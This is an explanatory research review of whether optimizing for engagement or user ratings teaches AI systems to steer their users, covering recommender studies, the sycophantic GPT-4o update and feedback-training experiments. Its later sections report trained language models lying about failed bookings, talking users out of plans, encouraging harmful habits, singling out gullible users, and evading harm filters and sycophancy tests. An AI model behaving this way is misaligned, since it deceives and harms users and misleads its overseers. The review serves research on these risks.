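The expected squared error of a guess c for a number with mean 0 and variance 1 is 1 + c². A guess just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected error now. It reduces the expected error at the next step by σ², the variance the other number would otherwise have had. The deliberately bad guess lowers the total expected error over two steps whenever σ² is above 0.25. It never lowers the expected error over a single step, and a learner fails the test to the extent that it makes such guesses anyway.

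The other test uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other ("defecting") whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. In this version, the agent plays against its own previous move, which it can't see. Its rewards are as follows:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +0.5 | 0 |

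In either row, defecting earns 0.5 more now. In either column, having cooperated last time adds 1 to the reward. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so that only the present round counts, and the intended behaviour is to defect every time. An agent fails if it cooperates more often than it defects. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here, despite its name, because it means giving up reward now to make the next round easier. An assistant does the same when it offers the clinic manager a reminder letter and gets a worse rating today as a result.

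Ordinary learning methods passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which engineers use to tune settings while a model trains. It runs many learners side by side and ranks them every T steps. It then overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. This is an outer loop, a slower process of selection around the ordinary training of each learner. The ranking used only each learner's score on the last of the T steps, so neither level of training added up rewards over time.

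Learners often failed with this outer loop. They failed more often when populations were large, because a large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying, and when intervals were short, because the procedure then has more chances to copy that learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 and found that learners cooperated only when the population was large enough and the interval was short enough.

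### Two ways to reward a later gain

Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they tested separately. One is that the outer loop optimises reward over more steps than the learner inside it. To test this, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the agent to maximise its total reward over the last T steps, while the inner learner was still trained on only the present step's reward. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than one.

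That can't be the full explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of a single step. The other explanation is that an agent's current and previous moves are correlated. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to benefit from its own earlier move.

If one of five cooperating agents, each earning 0, switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, so the procedure copies it over one of the others. The copy also earns 0.5, but only for one step. After that, each defector earns −0.5 because of its own previous defection, and the procedure starts overwriting defectors with cooperators. Defecting was the better move in every round, but the defectors lost because of the situation their earlier moves had created.

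Correlation can also mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Here the estimate was a plain average, and the agent acted at random one time in ten. If both rows of the table came up equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the agent would defect. But an agent that has been cooperating mostly gets 0 for cooperating, and during a run of defections it mostly gets −0.5 for defecting, so cooperation can end up with the higher estimate. In three of the five runs shown by Krueger and colleagues, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time, and such behaviour persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps.

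This result is more fragile than it looks. Only 10 of the 30 runs failed, and those failures depended on an artificial start. The agent began with a planted memory of a defection that had turned out badly, and it counted as having cooperated in the first round. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

Still, the same kind of correlation could easily arise in ratings from a product. Suppose some clinic managers have come to expect little and rate every reply 0.4 higher than demanding managers do:

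| | Rating of an analysis | Rating of a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding managers | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Easily pleased managers | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Every manager rates the analysis above the letter. But suppose the second group became easy to please because they had received letters for months, so that 90% of letters go to them and 90% of analyses go to demanding managers. Letters then average 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and analyses 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. A reward model fitted to these ratings, with no record of each manager's history, would score letters higher. Training on its scores would then produce more letters, even with a horizon of one turn.

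The effect disappears if the same manager compares both replies at the same moment, because each comparison then stays within one row of the table. Ordinary preference data consists of such comparisons, but a thumbs-up rates only one reply.

### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a rough model of a news site, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. Seeing an article always increases that type of reader's interest in its topic, which mimics the finding that people more readily believe claims they have seen before. It also changes how likely that type of reader is to come back, depending on how much they liked the topic. The recommender is a small neural network trained only to predict the current click.

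The experiment consisted of 20 trials with 20 recommenders each. Each trial was run both with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. With copying, the recommenders became accurate sooner, readers' interests shifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster, typically collapsing to a single type within a few hundred steps.

A better recommender might change its readers more just because it is better at showing them what they like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those from the copying condition had caused more change in both interests and audience than the others when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive that the outer loop reveals. The 60% threshold is specific to this simulation, but if the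 pattern is general, failing to find steering in weak models would be little reassurance about stronger ones.

In the simulation, selection could add to whatever drift already existed among readers. The pattern depended on the settings, holding when the types of reader were about equally common at the start and the audience changed faster than individual interests did. The simulation can't show that real readers drift, because Krueger and colleagues wrote the drift into its rules, and readers changed even without the outer loop.

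The researchers tried to remove the incentive with a method they call context swapping, which puts each learner in its own copy of the environment and rotates the learners among the copies after each step. If a learner sacrifices reward to improve its environment, the next learner placed there gets the benefit. The sacrifice no longer improves the first learner's rank, so it doesn't make the outer loop more likely to copy that learner.

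In both unit tests, this reduced the undesirable behaviour to near its ordinary level, although agents in small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also stopped Q-learning agents from settling into cooperation. In the news simulation, it made no clear difference to the drift caused by copying, and without copying it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because its copies diverge. If one copy's readers come to want sport and another's want politics, a recommender that has adapted to the first does badly in the second.

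### Choosing which assistant to release

Companies that make assistants also run outer loops. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between choosing among the saved versions of a model from one training run and deciding whether a new version should replace the current one. In both cases, the company measures finished models and keeps the one that does best. If the measurements include users' behaviour over several days, they can reflect effects that the training did not account for.

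Meta has described a system that comes close to Krueger and colleagues' arrangement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its reinforcement learning was myopic, because the model received part of a conversation and training scored only the next response. But Meta judged each new version by how much people used it in a seven-day trial against the current one. After the public launch, seven of eight versions increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the product, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much they used it.

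Depth is an average over only the people who used the product that week, so a version could raise it by driving away casual users. Krueger and colleagues modelled this kind of composition effect in their news site. It is an unlikely explanation here because breadth, which counts everyone in the trial, including those who stayed away, also rose for the successful versions.

Meta also trained each version on recent conversations with its predecessors. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. In a live trial, the first model scored 10.6% higher on depth and 1.6% higher on breadth. They attribute the gain to recent conversations showing more accurately where the current model needs to improve. The experiment does not show whether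 users had changed.

With such retraining, one version's effects on its users carry over into the next version's training data. This alone doesn't favour steering, because if one version made its users easier to please, the next version would get the benefit. Retraining rewards steering only when combined with a selection step or the kind of correlation that misled Q-learning.

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 shows how much a live trial can influence which model a company releases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*. By their account, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them down to a handful. In the live trial, users preferred the replies of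 a version called HH internally and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter and to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from trial users, and later called this "the wrong call".

Users' reactions can decide whether a model is released even when the training reward comes from elsewhere. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a Microsoft model that suggests edits to programmers as they type. During reinforcement learning, another language model graded the suggestions. Microsoft then ran live trials that took several measurements, including how many suggestions programmers accepted and dismissed.

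### How far the comparison holds

These outer loops are much weaker than the ones in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Their news simulation selected among 20 recommenders every ten steps, or dozens of times in a run of a few hundred steps. Meta tested eight versions over about nine months. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, and it chose the April one from a handful of finalists.

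A standard result about selection gives a sense of the difference. Suppose a company picks the best of n candidates by their score in a trial. On average, the winner's tendency to steer will exceed that of a typical candidate by

ρ × i(n) standard deviations,

where ρ is the correlation between that tendency and the trial score, and i(n) is how far the best of n scores typically lies above the mean. For scores that follow a bell curve, i(n) is about 1.16 for five candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 3.24 for 1,000. With a correlation of 0.1, choosing the best of five adds about 0.12 standard deviations. If every version passed the whole gain on to the next, eight releases would add a little over 0.9. That is not negligible, but the standard deviation itself may be tiny, because a company's candidates often differ only slightly in how it trained them.

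Noise in the trial makes ρ smaller, and long-term measures are especially noisy. *SERM* (2026) reports a live test of a new model that judges the relevance of search results. The model cut negative feedback from users by 1.2% but raised 14-day retention by only 0.036%, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.028). In the Copilot trials, the final version and its changes to the editor cut dismissed suggestions per user by 10%, but this was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. A company that uses figures like these to decide between close candidates will often choose by chance.

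The Copilot trials also show that a measure of users' reactions can improve without better answers. Microsoft reduced dismissals by 22% without changing the model, just by no longer showing programmers suggestions they had already ignored. This was a sensible product improvement, not steering, but a company that tracked only dismissals could not tell it from a better model.

Random assignment offers some protection against steering. All the candidates in a trial start with users whom earlier versions have already influenced, so any benefit from past steering goes to all of them equally, much as in context swapping. A candidate can gain only from changes it causes during the trial. A week leaves little time to lower someone's ambitions, but a manager who learns on Monday to ask for letters may well be rating them highly by Friday. A company that only compares satisfaction before and after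 a release lacks this protection.

People can also overrule the figures, which population-based training cannot do. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when live trials look good. Its testers noticed a problem with HH because flattery is visible in a single conversation. They would find it harder to notice a model that proposes slightly smaller tasks than it should, because each proposal can look like sound advice.

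Some remedies for sycophancy could make the outer loop better at detecting gains from steering. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), an initial explanation of the April update, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes work on measuring long-term usefulness. It also says the company pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and cares more about whether they did what they came for than about how long they spent.

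Like a longer training horizon, a longer trial would penalise replies that disappoint people later, but it would also give a version of the assistant more time to benefit from changes in its users. Return rates are a poor safeguard against this, because a manager who has given up on the spreadsheets may still come back every week for letters. It is better to measure whether users did what they came to do, provided the company records their goal before the assistant can change it.

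## Did the same prediction hold for recommender systems?

Billions of people used recommender systems, the software that chooses what appears in a social media feed or beside a video, long before they used chatbots. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that these systems were already changing their users. He thought a system built to maximise clicks could get more of them by changing what people like, so that their clicks become more predictable, than by showing them what they already like. He wrote that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he listed a resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

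Suppose one reader clicks on half the posts about politics and half the posts about sport, while a committed partisan clicks on 90% of posts that favour one party. A recommender system that turned the first reader into the second would raise its click rate from 50% to 90%, even if it got no better at judging what readers want.

The argument combines three claims: that some changes in users would raise the score, that the algorithms in use can find those changes, and that they have done so. The first claim is easy to accept in general, but extremism may not be the change that raises the score most.

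The second depends on the training horizon and on any outer loop, and platforms have been moving towards reinforcement learning that aims at long-term engagement. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, which they tested live on a large platform. Few users answer surveys about what they have watched, so a second model predicts how satisfied everyone else was. Its predictions feed into the reward, so it does much the same job as an assistant's reward model.

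The third claim is the most contested. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described but doubted that existing ones did. Making people more predictable is hard, zdgroff argued, and any gain from it could easily disappear in the noise or be tiny next to the gain from finding things people already want to click on.

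### Simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the incentive on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), two years before they published their framework for changing preferences. They represented each user's taste and each item of content as a direction on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 when they match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

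Users tend to choose items they value, but their choices are partly random, and how random depends on their taste. The researchers made choices more consistent for tastes near two points on the circle, 80° and 270°, and much more consistent near 270°. If a feed contained an even mix of everything, a user at 80° would get an average value of about 0.45 from each choice, and a user at 270° about 0.86. The system therefore gains by moving users to 270°. It can do this because users' tastes gradually shift to suit the content they expect to see, which they predict from their current feed. All users started near 130°, much closer to 80° than to 270°.

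Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the current step only and another to maximise it over a long horizon. They then scored the items users chose by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. The researchers used the random feed as a rough stand-in for how people would change without a recommender.

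| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the one-step system, but the things its users chose were worth nothing by their original standards. It had driven most of them into one small region of the circle. The one-step system pushed users the same way, but much less, so a system can change its users even when its training doesn't reward the change.

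The penalised version also earned reward for choices that users would have valued with their initial or random-feed tastes. It kept users' tastes much closer to where they started. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but a company would notice it. The engagement score fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the one-step system's score.

A real company can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 10,000 short records of what simulated users saw and chose. Its estimates correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But when the researchers trained the unpenalised system on this model instead of on the simulated users, the model estimated the sum of that system's three scores at 7.17, while the true sum was 3.36. A company relying on such estimates would have picked the better system but badly underestimated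 the harm done by the other.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define the second and third claims more precisely. Tampering is learnable if a system can raise its expected reward by influencing users' opinions. A system exploits tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. Evidence that users changed doesn't alone show that a system exploits tampering, because it might have recommended the same posts anyway.

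The researchers simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Seeing a post from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on posts from their own side, an effect loosely based on studies of polarisation on social media. The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning on five users. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed left-wing posts to the user, who was now more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist posts to the centrist user, whom it couldn't polarise.

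The most left-wing user in training starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Thirty left-wing posts would earn 12 clicks on average. The researchers capped click rates at 75%, so if n right-wing posts were enough to bring the user to the cap, 30 posts would earn 0.1n + 0.75(30 − n) clicks on average, which is more than 12 as long as n is 16 or less.

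A much cruder recommender, which chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever had the best record, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept producing the polarising strategy when a mostly harmless one would have done about as well. But the result also gives some support to zdgroff's doubt, since deliberate tampering earned little more than finding out what people already like. The comparison is imperfect because the random posts polarised some users by accident.

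In both simulations, as in Krueger and colleagues' work, the researchers set the rules for how users change. Carroll and colleagues also say they chose a setting in which the long-horizon system would act on its incentive. So the simulations support the second claim, at least for simple learners with three or six options at each step, but only studies of real people can support the third.

### YouTube

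In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the system's influence from the user's own choices. They took the viewing histories of 125 Americans, most of them viewers of far-right videos, and had four automated accounts watch the first 60 videos of each history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that person's history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, either taking the top suggestion each time or choosing at random from the sidebar or homepage.

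The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. When an account switched from far-right to moderate news, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos. If YouTube's system were making people extreme so that it could predict them more easily, one would expect its recommendations to push accounts toward partisan videos.

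However, the method treats any gap between what people watched and what YouTube recommended as the users' own preference. If YouTube had given someone a taste for conspiracy videos in 2017, the study would count that taste as theirs. The viewing data also begin in October 2021, more than two years after YouTube substantially changed its algorithm. Finally, automated accounts have no opinions, so they can't be used to test whether recommendations change people's views.

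Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested people instead, in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In three of the experiments, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some saw three suggestions that agreed with it and one that didn't, while others saw two of each.

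The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But their attitudes barely changed. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the few significant effects on policy attitudes were no larger than 0.05. The method could detect persuasion, because the first video, which the researchers assigned, did affect moderates' views. A fourth experiment, which showed some people increasingly extreme videos, also gave little sign of radicalisation.

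This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube's suggestions quickly radicalise ordinary viewers. It is weaker evidence against slow change, because the average session lasted 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues also don't rule out effects on small, susceptible groups.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

Several larger experiments removed or weakened the algorithm on real platforms. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that showing people less from politically like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts didn't reduce polarised attitudes. Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one had no detectable political effect either.

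*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment that was in effect a real version of Carroll and colleagues' random feed. An Indian platform similar to TikTok gave 2 million users randomly chosen posts for a month, while 6 million others kept their personalised feeds. Users with the random feed saw 27% fewer posts attacking India's Muslim minority, but also spent 35% less time on the platform. When they saw such a post, they were 18% more likely to share it. Users who had previously seen the most of these posts searched for them, spent less time on the platform and spent more on other platforms. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes and could rule out differences as small as five percentage points. Kalra concludes that people's behaviour depends mainly on tastes they already have.

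Switching an algorithm off, though, only shows whether its effects fade. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching it on as well as off. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points more likely to hold an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no measurable effect. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

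The accounts that people followed help to explain the asymmetry. The algorithm promoted posts by political activists, and users who tried it began to follow more accounts of conservative activists. Those accounts stay in a user's chronological feed after the algorithm is turned off. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of users who had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this may be why the Meta experiments found nothing. They can't rule out another explanation, that people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed react differently from everyone else.

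Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people have used such feeds for years. It is unknown whether the effects would keep growing.

Feelings can shift even faster. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved posts expressing contempt for opponents or for democratic norms up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. This changed how people felt about the other party, and seeing more such posts immediately made them sadder and angrier. A feed can clearly affect its users, but here the researchers chose the direction, so the experiment doesn't show that training for engagement would lead a feed to push users the same way.

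### Attitudes are not predictability

None of these experiments tests Russell's third claim directly, because none measures whether users became easier to predict. Someone can become more conservative and click less predictably, or keep the same politics and settle into watching mostly cooking videos. The shift on X only partly matches Russell's mechanism, which should push each user towards whichever habits are easiest to predict. The algorithm there moved opinion in one direction, mostly among Republicans and independents, and Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. Engagement also rose when people switched the algorithm on, but it was showing them far more popular posts, so the rise doesn't show that they had become more likely to engage with the same posts.

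A platform could measure predictability fairly easily. At the end of an experiment such as Kalra's, it could show both groups the same posts and check whose clicks a single model predicts better, using the same amount of data on each person. To meet Kasirzadeh and Evans's stricter definition, it would also have to show that training had favoured the recommendations that caused any difference in predictability, and had done so because of their effect on users.

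Outsiders can rarely do either, and they often learn about companies' own experiments only by accident. In 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off feed ranking for 0.05% of users. According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), these users engaged less and hid 50% more posts, but the company made more money from them. The public learned about the experiment three years later from leaked documents.

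The null results still make it unlikely that feeds transform most people's politics within weeks, and they fit zdgroff's view that existing tastes explain most of what people click on. They are weaker evidence about effects that build up over years or had already happened when the experiments began.

### From feeds to assistants

An assistant trained on ratings gains from users who are easy to please, and political extremism has no obvious connection with that. The clinic manager could switch parties without becoming any happier with a reminder letter. So the findings on polarisation, whether null or positive, don't apply directly to assistants. Findings on tastes and habits, such as whom people follow on X or what people in India share, are a more useful parallel.

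People also come to an assistant with more definite purposes. Someone scrolling through a feed usually has no task to complete, but the manager wants to know why patients miss appointments and will notice if they keep missing them. Kalra's most committed users went elsewhere when the platform stopped showing them what they wanted, and a manager with a pressing problem might do the same. This protection against steering is weaker when users can't easily check the result, as with relationship advice, or when they come mainly for company.

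On the other hand, an assistant has many more ways to influence people than a recommender, which can only choose among existing posts. An assistant writes its own replies and can answer a user's objections one by one. Training may not find the most effective replies, though, because there are far more to search through.

Personal memory could make any influence last longer, as followed accounts did on X. If an assistant records that the manager prefers short letters to analyses, that note can shape its replies long after the company has replaced the model that encouraged the preference. In a trial that replaced a steering model with a harmless one, the company might then see no change in what users ask for and wrongly conclude that the old model had never influenced them.

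## What happened when models were trained on simulated users?

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models learned to lie about failed bookings, talk users out of booking and encourage dangerous habits. Talking users out of booking is the closest any of these experiments comes to steering, though the researchers built the simulation so that honest replies would get poor ratings.

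### The training loop

The main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Williams and colleagues wanted to imitate a company that has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so they chose a method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). It makes replies labelled good more likely and replies labelled bad less likely, and it doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. Each round went as follows:

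1. The current model talks with simulated users. Every conversation starts from a different situation, taken from a stock of about 130,000 that another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written.
2. A language model playing the user rates each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers rank the conversations by these ratings. The top sixteenth count as thumbs-up, the bottom sixteenth count as thumbs-down, and the rest are thrown away.
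4. KTO updates the model on the replies in the selected conversations, and the next round uses the updated model.

The researchers repeated this until ratings stopped rising, then examined the highest-rated version because a company would probably keep that one.

The same label applies to every reply in a conversation, so training on two-turn conversations has a horizon of two turns. Like thumbs-up data from a product, the ranking also compares replies to different users, so a reply can count as good partly because its user was easy to please.

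| Setting | What the user brings | Replies per conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | 2 | To hide that the booking had failed, or discourage it |
| Advice | Doubts about whether to try something risky | 2 | To play down the risks |
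| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | 1 | To agree, however extreme the views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. This surprised the researchers, because KTO can only reinforce replies that the model produces, and the original model rarely produced harmful ones. They suggest that small variations between replies were enough, because slightly more indulgent replies got slightly better ratings and each round built on the last.

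In the therapy and politics conversations, the simulated users already want approval, and the model learns to give it. These conversations end after one reply, so they can show sycophancy but not steering. Only the booking and advice settings let a reply affect what the user does next.

### The failed booking

In one booking conversation, a user wants a weekend pass for a film festival but wonders whether reading subtitles for several films will be tiring. The assistant asks for the details and calls its booking tool, which returns an error that the user can't see. Every conversation in this setting reaches this point because the tool always fails.

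Before the extra training, the model told the user about a slight technical issue and offered to try again. Such admissions tended to get poor ratings. After training, the model claimed to have found the festival and invented a $50 pass for specific dates. In other conversations it announced bookings that didn't exist, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. Sometimes it cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

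Williams and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out harmful conversations before training. They told it that users couldn't see the tool's messages and that hiding an error counted as deception. The model being trained learned to discourage bookings instead of lying about them. It told the festival-goer that subtitles can indeed be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before committing to a pass.

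For example, suppose users rate an honest admission 4 out of 10, a lie 9, and a thoughtful-sounding doubt about the trip 7. Without a filter, training favours the lie. If a filter removes the lies but misses the doubts, training favours the doubts over the honest admission.

The result closely resembles the clinic example. The assistant can't do what the user asked, so it steers the user towards something it can do, with advice that sounds reasonable. A friend might say the same thing about subtitles, but the assistant says it while concealing a failed booking.

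The researchers note that users would probably discover the lies eventually. Someone who wrongly believes they have a festival pass will find out at the door, so a longer training horizon could penalise the lie. It would do much less to penalise discouragement, because a user who has dropped the idea has no lie to discover.

However, the experiment doesn't establish why the discouraging replies got good ratings. Perhaps users gave up on the booking and their next message was easier to answer, which would be steering. The replies may instead have been rated well immediately because they didn't mention an error and took the user's worry seriously. Williams and colleagues counted how often the model discouraged a booking, but not how often the user then abandoned it. Training on the first reply's rating alone could separate the explanations. If the model still discouraged bookings, an easier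 second turn couldn't be the cause.

The paper's preprint (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes examples of what the models wrote when asked to reason before replying. One user wanted to fly to Bali but was nervous about the monkeys there. The model trained without a filter wrote that mentioning the error was "not helpful". The model trained with a filter planned to suggest other dates or destinations where the user might meet fewer monkeys, and described this as reassuring and empathetic. This written reasoning may not show what actually produced a reply, but a company that monitored it for signs of manipulation would have found what looked like concern for the user.

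### Advice that raises later ratings

In the advice setting, the simulation explicitly rewards a change in what the user does. One user has had an organ transplant and is thinking of skipping a day's dose of anti-rejection medicine. After the assistant replies, GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely this user is to go ahead, and the simulation decides at random, with that probability, whether they do. Users who go ahead have a good experience, tell the assistant about it and tend to rate its next reply more highly.

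The trained model assured a simulated transplant patient that skipping one dose wouldn't matter much. The patient skipped it and reported feeling free, and the model responded with delight. In this setting, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks of what users were considering, and many more users went ahead.

This is better evidence of influence than the booking result, because the researchers measured what users did after the reply. It also matches the incentive Carroll and colleagues describe, in which an assistant gains by changing the person who will judge it next. Part of the gain may still have come from the first rating, since these users disliked replies that refused to engage with them.

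The weakness is that the researchers wrote the later gain into the rules. They call this unrealistic, since harmful choices don't reliably make people happier, but it is more believable over a day than over a year. A transplant patient could easily feel fine on the evening after a missed dose, and a conversation that ends that evening won't include any later consequences.

### Picking out two users in a hundred

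In the experiments so far, every user was gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. That is hard to believe of people seeking therapy, because many would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable users with users who weren't. Each user came with notes like those an assistant might keep in memory, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Gameable users gave high ratings to replies that approved of, say, their overspending, while the others preferred replies that told them to stop.

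Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating everyone else properly. One example used two versions of Mateo, a man who had yelled at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for admitting the problem and offered to look into its causes. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

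A short calculation explains why such a small group matters. Suppose a harmful reply gains g points with a gameable user and loses l points with anyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, harmful replies raise the average rating only if

0.02 × g > 0.98 × l,

so the gain must be more than 49 times the loss. If the model can tell them apart perfectly, it can gain g with the 2% and lose nothing with the rest. A small share of gameable users gives the model fewer examples to learn from, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

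The model also learned to tell users apart when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, Williams and colleagues wrote notes that differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use notes about gullibility. When both kinds of user started with identical notes and messages, the model could only tell them apart by talking to them, and it made many mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

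These therapy users want approval from the start and don't change, so the result is targeted sycophancy rather than steering. But the same incentive would apply to an assistant that proposes smaller tasks only to people who tend to accept them. It could avoid annoying managers who insist on a full analysis, and a company's average figures would barely change.

### Safety data, filters and tests

Williams and colleagues also added standard safety data, consisting of human judgements about which replies are harmless, to each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

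Filtering worked better, but not reliably. The researchers tried four kinds of filter, all using GPT-4o-mini:

- a simple question about whether the assistant had behaved harmfully;
- the same judgement, guided by a long list of principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with removal of anything above 2;
- a version that kept harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid.

Each often reduced harm, but none was clearly best, and combining the last two didn't add their benefits together.

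In therapy and politics, the filters removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. If mildly indulgent replies get better ratings than firm ones, training can make the model more indulgent than any example it has seen. The same filters would probably have worked better at checking replies before users saw them. In booking and advice, the filters missed much of the harmful behaviour.

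Yet GPT-4o-mini could recognise the discouragement when asked about it directly, and the researchers used it to count how often the assistant tried to talk users out of booking. The filter did not include that specific question, and a company would have to suspect this behaviour before thinking to add it.

Standard tests gave little warning either. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answers to quiz questions when the user suggests an answer, and the other whether it praises a piece of work more when the user likes it. Higher scores are worse:

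| Model | Sycophancy, quiz answers | Sycophancy, praise | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
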